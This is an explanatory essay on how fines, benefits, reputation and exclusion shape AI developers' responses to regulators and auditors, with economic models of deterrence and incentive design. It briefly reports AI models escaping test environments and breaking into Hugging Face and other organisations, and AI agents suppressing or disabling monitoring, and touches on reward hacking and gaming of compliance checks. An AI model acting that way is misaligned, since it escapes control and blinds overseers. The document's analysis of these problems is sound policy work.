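# How rewards, reputation and threats of exclusion shape the way AI developers and AI systems respond to external review

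## Who reviews AI developers and what developers stand to gain or lose

External review of an AI developer is an examination of the company or its models by an outsider, such as a regulator, an auditor, an independent evaluator or a prospective customer. Developers build and release AI models, and the few that build the most capable ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. California has had a law on the safety of frontier models since January 2026, and since August the European Union has had the power to fine the companies that make them. The effect of review depends as much on what a developer stands to gain or lose, and who decides that, as on how closely reviewers look. A developer that loses nothing when a reviewer catches it being careless, and gains nothing by taking care, will mostly carry on as before.

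### The principal-agent problem

Economists study this kind of relationship as the principal-agent problem. The principal wants something done, and the agent does it and knows more than the principal about how the work went. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it tested a new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and found the risk acceptable. The regulator has a forty-page report, which could look nearly the same whether the testing was careful or careless. The developer knows whether its team spent two months or four days on the tests, whether the testers tried hard to draw out the dangerous ability or stopped at the first reassuring result, and whether anybody raised doubts that the report leaves out.

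Economists use the term "hidden action" for conduct that the principal, here the reviewer, cannot observe. Careful testing costs money and delays a release, and the developer gets nothing back for it if the reviewer cannot tell it from careless testing. Rewarding good reports does not help much, since a careless developer can write one too. The reviewer has to see more of the conduct itself or attach consequences to something that careless conduct tends to cause, such as a later accident.

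In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The company told the state's lawyers that it had lost control of its models more than 80 times during testing, but the lawyers say it refused to give details of the full set of incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the figure counts the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks.

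OpenAI disputes that account. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled. The state depends on OpenAI to learn how carefully the company ran its tests. Other companies present the same difficulty. Developers have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

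### Three kinds of agent

OpenAI says that it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, days after it began. So the company was in the same position as the state, because it had set its models a task and could not see what they were doing. The industry calls such models "agents" because they carry out tasks on their own, but in economics the word covers anyone who acts for someone else. A reviewer who wants safe conduct depends on at least three kinds of agent, and they respond to different things.

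An AI developer responds to money, market access and legal liability. It can weigh a possible fine against the profit from an earlier release, hire lawyers, or leave a market.

A developer's employees respond to pay, promotion, their professional standing and their consciences, and they can resign. A fine on the company affects an engineer personally only if managers pass it on, for example by tying bonuses to safety as well as to release dates. If they don't, the company may face a large penalty for carelessness while everyone who could prevent it has a personal reason to hurry.

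An AI system has no money or licence to lose. Its developer trains it by reinforcing some behaviours and discouraging others, so an outside sanction can affect it only through the developer's response. AI systems can also conceal things from their developers. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI found AI agents inside the company suppressing monitoring alerts and disabling monitoring.

### The EU AI Office

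The AI Office has the widest formal powers of any reviewer. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, loss of control or help with biological weapons. The Commission could not penalize providers for breaching these duties until 2 August 2026.

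The European Commission can now fine AI model providers under Article 101 of the EU AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission may fine a provider for breaking the rules, whether deliberately or through negligence. It may also fine a provider that withholds information, supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate, or ignores an order to correct a problem. The grounds covering information and access bear directly on hidden action, because a provider can be fined for keeping evidence from the reviewer, whatever the underlying conduct was.

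Under Article 93 of the European Commission's text, the Commission can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This could cost a developer with many European customers far more than a fine.

The AI Office starts with technical discussions with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The next step is a request for information, which must set a deadline and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer. After that the Commission can evaluate the model itself, demand changes and finally impose a fine. The provider has a right to answer preliminary findings before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

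The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, on the weekend of 29 August, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions.

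According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies received requests about safety and about twenty received requests about copyright and training data. The safety requests covered how developers protect their models, how they monitor them after release, and what independent evaluation the models undergo. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among the companies.

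In October the Commission asked both OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents, because Anthropic had also disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The outcome is hard to predict, partly because the AI Act exempts some research activity and the escapes happened during internal testing. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment.

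Whether developers should fear these powers also depends on staff and political will. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. That is a small team to test the claims of some of the richest companies in the world. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on developers' accounts. As for political will, the US president, Donald Trump, accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would probably draw a similar response.

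### The EU Code of Practice

The EU also offers developers benefits for signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance would give them. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

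The Commission lists twenty-one companies as full signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but by another route. The benefit of signing is therefore modest, and Meta evidently judged that it could do without it.

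### California's SB 53

California's equivalent is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), these larger companies must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

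Under Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to publish what it must, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A single maximum penalty would equal 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just big enough to count as large, and a far smaller share for OpenAI. The more interesting feature is the duty to follow one's own framework, which lets the state enforce a company's published promises but may also encourage companies to promise less.

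SB 53 has had little visible use so far. In February a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53, which the company disputed (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). When the Attorney General sued in November, both his claims were under older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. Penalties for unfair competition are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and would stay small unless the court counted thousands of violations. But the state is also asking the judge to order changes to OpenAI's testing and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those remedies could hurt OpenAI much more than the $1 million penalty in SB 53, which is probably part of their appeal.

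### Institutes, evaluators and customers

Most other reviewers cannot compel developers to cooperate. Government testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models mostly by agreement with the companies. So do independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline, or offer a shorter test on an earlier version. The evaluator can publish what it finds, which affects the developer's reputation, but the developer may not invite it back if it publishes too freely.

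Until August, the EU could not require developers to give it access to their models. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, and Virkkunen said in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that such access would become mandatory "where necessary" once the EU's new powers took effect. In the United States, some members of Congress want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. California has instead chosen a voluntary scheme of private verifiers, which starts in January 2027.

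Large customers can put pressure on a developer simply by no longer buying from it. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 is the best-known case. Businesses that build products on a developer's model can also complain to the AI Office, which may open an inquiry if the complaint is well supported. Governments can also cut off other customers' access to a product. China Daily (2026) reported that in June Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Department of Commerce on national security grounds, and that users in Europe lost access too.

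### Two conditions and four levers

Two conditions must hold for rewards and penalties to change what developers do. The compliance condition is that following the rules must leave the developer better off than secretly breaking them. This is true when the cost of careful testing plus the revenue lost to delay is less than what the developer would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. Hidden action weakens a penalty by lowering that chance. For a company that considers only the average outcome, a €600 million fine with a one-in-a-hundred chance of discovery amounts to an expected loss of €6 million.

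The participation condition is that submitting to review leaves the developer better off than staying outside it. In the EU, staying outside means giving up European customers, so the condition probably holds by a wide margin for most large companies. It can easily fail when review is voluntary. The two conditions can also conflict, because harsher consequences for whatever a voluntary review finds discourage cheating among the developers that take part but also make all developers less willing to take part.

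Reviewers have four main levers for meeting these conditions.

| Lever | What is at stake for the developer | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million in the EU, whichever is higher; up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 | European Commission; California courts, in suits by the Attorney General |
| Benefit | Less paperwork, legal certainty and credit when a fine is set; new contracts | European Commission; large customers |
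| Reputation | Trust among customers, staff, investors and the public | Anyone who can publish a finding, including evaluators, testing institutes, regulators and the victims of an incident |
| Exclusion | Loss of a market, a contract or permission to supply a model | European Commission; national governments; large customers |

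## Setting sanctions and benefits so that both joining and complying pay

A fine can be too small to deter a violation, or so large that it drives honest companies away. The right size depends on how much a developer gains by cutting corners and on how well the reviewer can tell a careless developer from a careful one.

### Becker's account of deterrence

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to get more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. He had tax evasion and white-collar crime in mind as well as burglary, so his account applies fairly easily to companies.

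For a company that considers only the average outcome, a violation is profitable when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If a violation brings in €100 million, a reviewer who catches half of all violators needs a fine of more than €200 million to deter it, and a reviewer who catches one in a hundred needs a fine of more than €10 billion.

If offenders respond only to the average penalty, a small chance of a huge fine can deter them as well as a large chance of a small one. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy is then to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously, because catching them takes investigators and courts, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. The argument is stronger for offenders who dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin frightens them more than the average suggests. For offenders who enjoy risk, as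 people who start AI companies may well do, the chance of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. Becker noted that experienced judges tend to think certainty deters better than severity. In his model, that is true only if offenders enjoy risk.

Rare, enormous fines can also discourage developers from joining, which Becker's condition does not cover. Because reviewers make mistakes, a careful developer may avoid review rather than face even a small chance of a ruinous fine.

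### A model with mistaken sanctions

Suppose a developer can join a review scheme and follow its rules, join and secretly break them, or stay outside. The values below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of being in the scheme, such as market access | €480 million |
| C | Cost of following the rules | €200 million |
| G | Extra gain from secretly breaking them, such as an earlier release | €350 million |
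| H | Cost of hiding the violation | €100 million |
| F | Loss from a sanction, including fines and lost business | To be found |
| p_cheat | Chance of a sanction for a developer that cheats | 50% |
| p_honest | Chance of a mistaken sanction for a developer that follows the rules | 6% |

The payoffs are:

- Join and follow the rules: V − C − p_honest × F
- Join and cheat: V + G − H − p_cheat × F
- Stay outside: 0

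A cheat gains G and also saves C, the cost of doing the work properly. Following the rules pays better than cheating when

F > (G + C − H) / (p_cheat − p_honest)

In the example this is €450 million divided by 0.44, or about €1.02 billion. This is the compliance condition. Becker's rule is the special case in which the reviewer never punishes an honest developer. The participation condition, that joining honestly pays better than staying outside, holds when

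F < (V − C) / p_honest

The upper limit is €280 million divided by 0.06, or about €4.67 billion. Any sanction between €1.02 billion and €4.67 billion therefore keeps honest developers in and makes cheating unprofitable. A sanction of €1.46 billion leaves the most room for error on both sides, because an honest developer is then €192 million better off than either a cheat or a company that stays out.

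There may be no such range. Putting the two limits together shows that a workable sanction exists only if

p_cheat / p_honest > 1 + (G + C − H) / (V − C)

With the example values, a developer that cheats must be at least 2.6 times as likely to be sanctioned as an honest one. If the reviewer wrongly punishes 6% of honest developers, it must punish at least 16% of cheating developers. Below that rate, any fine large enough to deter cheating also drives honest developers away.

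This condition is harder for small countries to meet than for large ones. A developer that sells the same model everywhere saves about as much by skimping on tests whichever country requires them, but it gains less from access to a small market. If V were €240 million in the example, honest developers would leave at any sanction above €667 million, but stopping cheating would take a sanction of €1.02 billion. The EU has a much wider range of workable sanctions than a country the size of the UK acting alone.

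### Better detection or a bigger fine

The next table starts from the €1.46 billion sanction and changes one value at a time. A negative number means that the condition fails.

| Change | Advantage of complying over cheating (€ million) | Advantage of joining over staying out (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 192 | 192 |
| Sanction halved | −129 | 236 |
| Sanction raised by half | 514 | 149 |
| Detection of cheats halved, to 25% | −173 | 192 |
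| Detection of cheats raised by half, to 75% | 557 | 192 |
| Mistaken sanctions halved, to 3% | 236 | 236 |
| Gain from cheating raised by half | 17 | 192 |

Halving either the sanction or the detection rate makes cheating more attractive than complying. Raising either makes complying the better choice by a comfortable margin, but a larger sanction also discourages joining, because honest developers are sometimes sanctioned by mistake. Better detection deters cheating slightly more than a larger sanction does, and it puts no extra burden on honest developers. Reducing mistaken sanctions encourages both joining and complying.

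Better detection helps only if the reviewer becomes better at telling careless developers from careful ones. A reviewer that simply became quicker to accuse might raise both probabilities by half, to 75% and 9%, which would have exactly the same effect as raising the sanction by half. Telling the two kinds of developer apart requires evidence that a careless developer would find hard to produce, such as complete test logs, direct access to the model or confidential reports from staff. Such evidence costs money, and a reviewer that expects little cheating may not bother to collect it. Economists study this problem as an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to break a rule and the other whether to pay for an inspection.

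The model covers a single decision. A developer that deals with the same reviewer for years also risks losing future access, so it faces a larger sanction than the fine alone.

### Legal maximums

American state laws on frontier AI allow fines of roughly a thousandth of the sanction in this example. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and, according to the text on Public.law, ties the amount to the violation's severity. If the state catches and penalizes a violation half the time, the developer's expected cost is at most $500,000, so the fine deters only violations that would gain it less than that.

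A developer with annual sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty, about every 26 minutes. Suppose skipping some tests lets it release a model one week early, and the new model adds 5% to sales. The extra week is worth about $19 million, nearly forty times what the penalty can deter. The state would have to prove about forty separate violations, each with the maximum penalty, to deter the early release. The maximum penalty is a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets as a threshold for catastrophic risk.

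With the same 50% chance of a sanction, the EU's maximum fine of €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion would deter violations that gain it up to €300 million, or about fifteen weeks' head start on the same assumptions. That is a real deterrent, but it falls short of the €1.02 billion sanction in the model. A 3% fine could reach that amount only if the company had sales of about €34 billion or more. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw an AI model could make up the difference, since the €1.02 billion includes lost business.

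Amendments to California's bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which probably lowered the chance of detection. A third change exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, which protects honest developers from mistaken sanctions. In terms of the model, the first two changes weakened compliance and the third made the law easier for honest companies to accept.

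New York amended its law to align more closely with California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the state cut its maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also delayed enforcement until January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law in July, with duties that start in January 2027, but its requirement for outside audits does not apply until a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits may deter violations more than the fines do.

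The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A 90-day violation could then cost $90 million, or an expected $45 million if the chance of a sanction were 50%, which would be enough to deter the one-week head start. Daily penalties also make sense because the gain from a violation usually grows with time. The bill is still some way from becoming law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that its sponsors were rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive.

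Legislatures could also tie the maximum fine to something other than turnover, such as the cost of training the developer's largest model. A start-up with a dangerous model may have few customers and so little turnover, while a conglomerate's turnover includes businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Training cost would track the scale of a developer's AI work better, but it would be a poor measure for specialised models, such as those that design proteins, which may be cheap to train and still dangerous.

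If a court makes a company give up its profits from a violation, as California has requested in its case against OpenAI, no one has to estimate those profits in advance. That alone isn't enough, because a company that loses the profits only half the time still comes out ahead on average.

### Benefits that a developer can lose

Reviewers can also raise V, the value of being in the scheme. This may be the only way to get a voluntary scheme started, because the value of joining often depends on who else has joined. A certificate held by one small developer impresses few customers, and a common testing standard protects a careful company from less careful rivals only if they follow it too.

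Suppose membership is worth €800 million to a developer when the scheme covers the whole frontier industry, and proportionally less when it covers less. The €480 million in the example then corresponds to 60% coverage. With a sanction of €1.46 billion, an honest developer needs at least €288 million from membership to offset the cost of the rules and the risk of a mistaken sanction, which requires at least 36% coverage. Below that level honest developers stay out, so the scheme never grows large enough to attract them. A government can solve this by offering members a benefit worth at least €288 million regardless of how many others join.

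Benefits encourage developers to join, but they encourage compliance only if developers lose them when sanctioned. In the example, a fine of €600 million is too small to deter cheating. If the sanction also took away a benefit worth €430 million, the total loss would be €1.03 billion, which is just enough. Joining would also become about €400 million more attractive, because an honest developer would keep the benefit 94% of the time.

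Protection from lawsuits can reward developers for both joining a review scheme and complying with it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose to apply, and the private body would audit them every year against its published safety and security standards. In return, they would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful injury or loss) when customers misuse their models. They would lose this protection if the private body withdrew their certificate, or if they behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

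Ball's main argument for the protection is that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks it would be just as unreasonable to make AI developers pay for everything people do with AI. He also thinks juries without expertise would set the industry's first real standards, case by case and unpredictably. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. His example is a model that escapes from a company's internal systems and harms outsiders, so a certified company would still be liable for an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

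One objection to protecting certified developers from liability is that it removes a reason to take care. Suppose criminals might use a model to cause €2 billion of damage, and safeguards costing €60 million would cut the chance of this from 10% to 5%. If courts always made the developer pay, it would buy the safeguards because they would save it €100 million on average. With the protection, they would save it nothing, so it would buy them only if it feared losing its certificate. Even if losing the certificate brought back the full €200 million of expected liability, the private certifying body would have to notice missing safeguards more than 30% of the time for the safeguards to be worth buying. Protection is also worth more to a careless developer than to a careful one (€200 million against €100 million in this example), so the scheme will attract companies that the auditors ought to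 turn away.

Ball's proposal denies protection for recklessness and gross negligence, but a company whose skimping on safeguards is only ordinary negligence would probably keep it. His better reply is that lawsuits are already a weak incentive. Most end in dismissal or settlement, awards for similar harms vary widely, and only about half the money reaches the victims. If courts made the developer pay in fewer than 60% of cases, the safeguards in the example would not be worth buying even without the protection. So whether the proposal helps or does harm depends on whether auditors are better or worse than courts at noticing carelessness.

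Ball also suggests weaker versions. The protection could apply only to incidents that cause less than, for example, $500 million in damage. Alternatively, courts could presume that the developer took reasonable care and let victims rebut this with evidence, although Ball expects that some companies would then decline to join. For catastrophic risk the damage limit seems better, because it protects developers from many smaller claims and leaves them liable for the disasters that reviewers worry about most.

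Private verifiers have since become part of the debate in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would have the federal government license and oversee them. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, has welcomed the bill.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has to a fine or a damages award. Suppose a start-up has assets of €300 million and could gain €200 million from a violation that has a 50% chance of being detected. Even if the sanction is €1.46 billion, the start-up can lose only €300 million, or €150 million on average, so cheating is profitable. Raising the fine would make no difference. A company close to bankruptcy has even less to lose, and more reason to risk an early release.

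Large developers have the same problem with the worst harms. A company worth hundreds of billions of euros could not pay for a pandemic that its model had helped someone start. Its owners would lose only their shares, so they have a financial reason to treat a disaster that costs ten times the company's value as no worse than one that just bankrupts it.

One remedy is to require developers to buy insurance or deposit money before they release a model. An insurer that has to pay for accidents also has a reason to check how careful its client is. But insurers may refuse to cover developers. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability in the United States in the 1980s made insurance unaffordable, and sometimes unavailable, for makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment. AI catastrophes would be even harder to price because they have no claims history. For harms that no company could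 pay for, reviewers have to rely mainly on checks before release and on the power to block a release.

### Competitive pressure

Competition raises G, the gain from cheating. An early release is worth much more to a developer when a rival is about to release a similar model, because customers may choose whichever comes first and stay with it. In the example, the compliance condition still holds if G rises by up to 55%. If G doubled, the smallest effective sanction would rise from €1.02 billion to €1.82 billion. A fine that a legislature sets when competition is weak can therefore become too small as competition increases.

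Competition also makes each developer's earnings depend on what the others do. Suppose two developers each earn €100 million if both test carefully. If only one hurries, it earns €140 million and the other earns €50 million. If both hurry, each earns €80 million, because neither gets a head start and accidents cost them money. Each earns more by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and earn less than if both had tested carefully.

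If hurrying carries an expected sanction of more than €40 million, each company does better by testing carefully. Neither pays the sanction, and each earns €20 million more than it would without the rule, which helps explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. The sanction has to apply to both companies. If it applied to only one, that company would test carefully and earn €50 million while its rival hurried and earned €140 million, and it would soon ask for an exemption or consider moving.

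### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A rule can also fail even when every company obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a market in which one company builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for either company or for both. The companies agree how to split the revenue, the general developer brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can then improve it further. Either company can withdraw if it expects to lose money.

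The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that customers pay more for safer products, which gives both companies some reason to invest in safety without any rule. The second is that each further safety improvement costs more than the last, so sharing the work is cheaper than leaving it all to one company.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and the final product earns revenue equal to that number. Raising safety by some amount costs a company the square of that amount. If the companies split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25 to safety, so final safety is 0.50 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

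Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the general developer, to deliver safety of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the product already reaches. The specialist must make up any shortfall, so the general developer can stop spending on safety. The specialist raises safety from 0 to 0.49 alone and makes a profit of only 0.0049, while the general developer's profit rises to 0.245. Final safety falls to 0.49 because the specialist has no reason to exceed the minimum.

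That is a small drop, but with an equal split any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 also lowers safety, and the lowest of these cuts it by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues also let the two companies renegotiate the split once they know the rule. The general developer then gets about 88% of the revenue and does half the safety work, and final safety is still 0.49. They proved that, with costs of this form, some minimum below the unregulated level always reduces safety, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue.

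Putting the rule on the general developer avoids the problem. If the general developer had to reach a safety level of 0.40, the specialist would still add its usual 0.25, for a final safety of 0.65, but the general developer would earn less than before. Regulating both can leave everyone better off. With a minimum of 0.50 for the general developer and 1.00 for the specialist, final safety doubles to 1.00 and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A private agreement would not have achieved this, because each company would have earned more by spending less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in 49,686 simulated games where the companies invested in performance as well as safety. Rules backfired when they were weak and fell mainly on the specialist.

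The result is a warning about a particular kind of rule, and how far it applies depends on whether customers pay for safety. If they didn't, companies would spend nothing on safety without regulation, and a weak minimum could not make matters worse. Customers probably do pay for protection against everyday failures such as wrong medical advice, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against catastrophes that would mostly hurt other people. SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models also put duties on the general developer, where they are less likely to backfire. Proposals to regulate only how people use AI, and not the underlying models, carry a greater risk.

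Laufer and colleagues also assume that companies always obey the minimum, but whether they do may depend on fines. Suppose the general developer stops spending on safety because the specialist must reach 0.49, but the specialist expects to get away with breaking the rule. The specialist would then add only the 0.25 that serves its own interest, and the product would be half as safe as with no regulation.

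## Rewarding results that a reviewer can only partly measure

A large enough fine makes a developer careful about whatever the reviewer checks. Reviewers can easily check a model's score on a published safety test. It is much harder to check how seriously the developer looked for dangers that no test covers, although one of those may cause the disaster. If €1 billion depends on the score, the developer has good reason to move its best people from looking for those dangers to working on the test.

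### The multitask model

Employers often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure and reward part of an employee's work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) explains this with a model in which the agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model both sides can be right, because the reward raises total effort but also draws effort away from anything it doesn't cover.

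Suppose a developer's safety team can prepare a model for a published test or search for unknown failures. Without any outside reward, the team would spend a total of ten weeks on the two tasks, because the company wants to avoid embarrassing accidents, and it has no preference about how to divide the time. The public value of each task, in millions of euros, is ten times the square root of the weeks spent on it, so the first weeks on either task add the most value. If the reviewer pays a flat fee and asks for five weeks on each, the public gains about €44.7 million.

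If the reviewer pays for a better test score instead, the team earns nothing from the search and drops it. Suppose the reward is large enough that the team now works 16 weeks, all on the test. The public gains €40 million, less than under the flat fee, even though the team works six more weeks. With a tiny reward, the team would still drop the search but would work only its original ten weeks, and the public would gain €31.6 million. The team would have to spend 20 weeks on the test to match the public gain from ten weeks of work under the flat fee.

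Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a more general result for jobs that are worthless if the agent neglects the unmeasured part. If any bonus must be proportional to the measure, the best contract has no bonus, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. They used this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although commercial clients often do. Commercial building is more standardized, so the client can check the quality as well as the date.

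A flat fee works only if the developer is willing to search for failures without being rewarded for it. It will probably search for failures that would annoy its customers, but it may not search at all for catastrophes that would mostly hurt strangers. In that case the reviewer has to measure the search, even if only crudely.

Preparing for the test usually takes only some time away from the search, because partly different people do the two jobs. A weak reward can then be better than either a strong one or none. If the developer doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward is:

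Reward per extra week on the test = value of that week − (weeks of search lost × value of a week of search)

Suppose an extra week on the test is worth €2 million to the public and a week of search is worth €3 million.

| Effect of an extra week on the test | Best reward for that week (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Adds 0.3 weeks of search | 2.9 |
| No effect on the search | 2.0 |
| Takes 0.5 weeks from the search | 0.5 |
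| Takes two-thirds of a week | 0 |
| Takes 0.8 weeks | −0.4 |

The first row could describe a developer that builds testing tools for the published test and then uses them in the search. In the last row, the reviewer should in theory penalize good scores, but a developer could respond by doing badly on purpose, so in practice the reviewer should attach no reward or penalty to the score. If the score is noisy and the developer dislikes risk, the best positive reward is smaller than the one the formula gives.

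Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that a principal can encourage a task by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. For a frontier developer, the search for failures competes mainly with releasing early. If a regulator required eight weeks between the end of training and the release, the developer could not release any sooner by cutting the search short within those weeks. They also suggest separating the jobs. A reviewer could pay one team by results to run the published test and pay another a flat fee to look for unknown failures.

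Their evidence comes from ordinary firms. Manufacturers seldom pay workers by the piece, and those that do often inspect quality carefully. Electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. These patterns fit the model but don't test it directly, and none of them involves a regulator. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theory to AI models that learn to exploit imperfect tests.

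Burnat and Davidson (2026) make a similar distinction in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, which models companies that sell AI systems. A vendor can spend money on being easy to audit, which helps it win contracts, or on reducing harm. Its customers can monitor it, but this is worthwhile only if they could act on what they find. When changing vendors becomes expensive, customers monitor less, so the vendor runs less risk of discovery and does less to reduce harm. In the model, independent audit rights, incident reporting and liability for harm all counter this, because the vendor can't weaken them by making itself harder to audit.

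### Gaming continuous monitoring

Gaming means improving the measured result without improving what the measure stands for. Regular reporting gives a company many chances to do it. Burnat and Davidson's *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (2026) simulates a company that reports one number between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds. The rounds represent six years of twice-yearly reports, the frequency the EU sets for the largest online platforms. For an AI developer, the number might be the share of dangerous requests a model refuses.

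The true figure moves up and down at random. The auditor picks an inspection policy, the company then picks a way of reporting, and neither revises its plan. In the rounds it inspects, the auditor learns the true figure and flags the report if the reported figure differs from it by more than a margin allowed for sampling error. When the reported figure is 0.5, that margin is about 0.031 for a report on 1,000 cases and 0.098 for a report on 100.

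Burnat and Davidson tried five ways of reporting against five inspection policies and ran each pair 30 times. The table shows the results when the auditor inspects every third round. A run in which the auditor notices nothing counts as 12 rounds.

| What the company does | Average rounds before the auditor notices |
|---|---|
| Timing: reports the figure from two rounds earlier | 6.4 |
| Timing: adds 0.05, but only in rounds without an inspection | Never |
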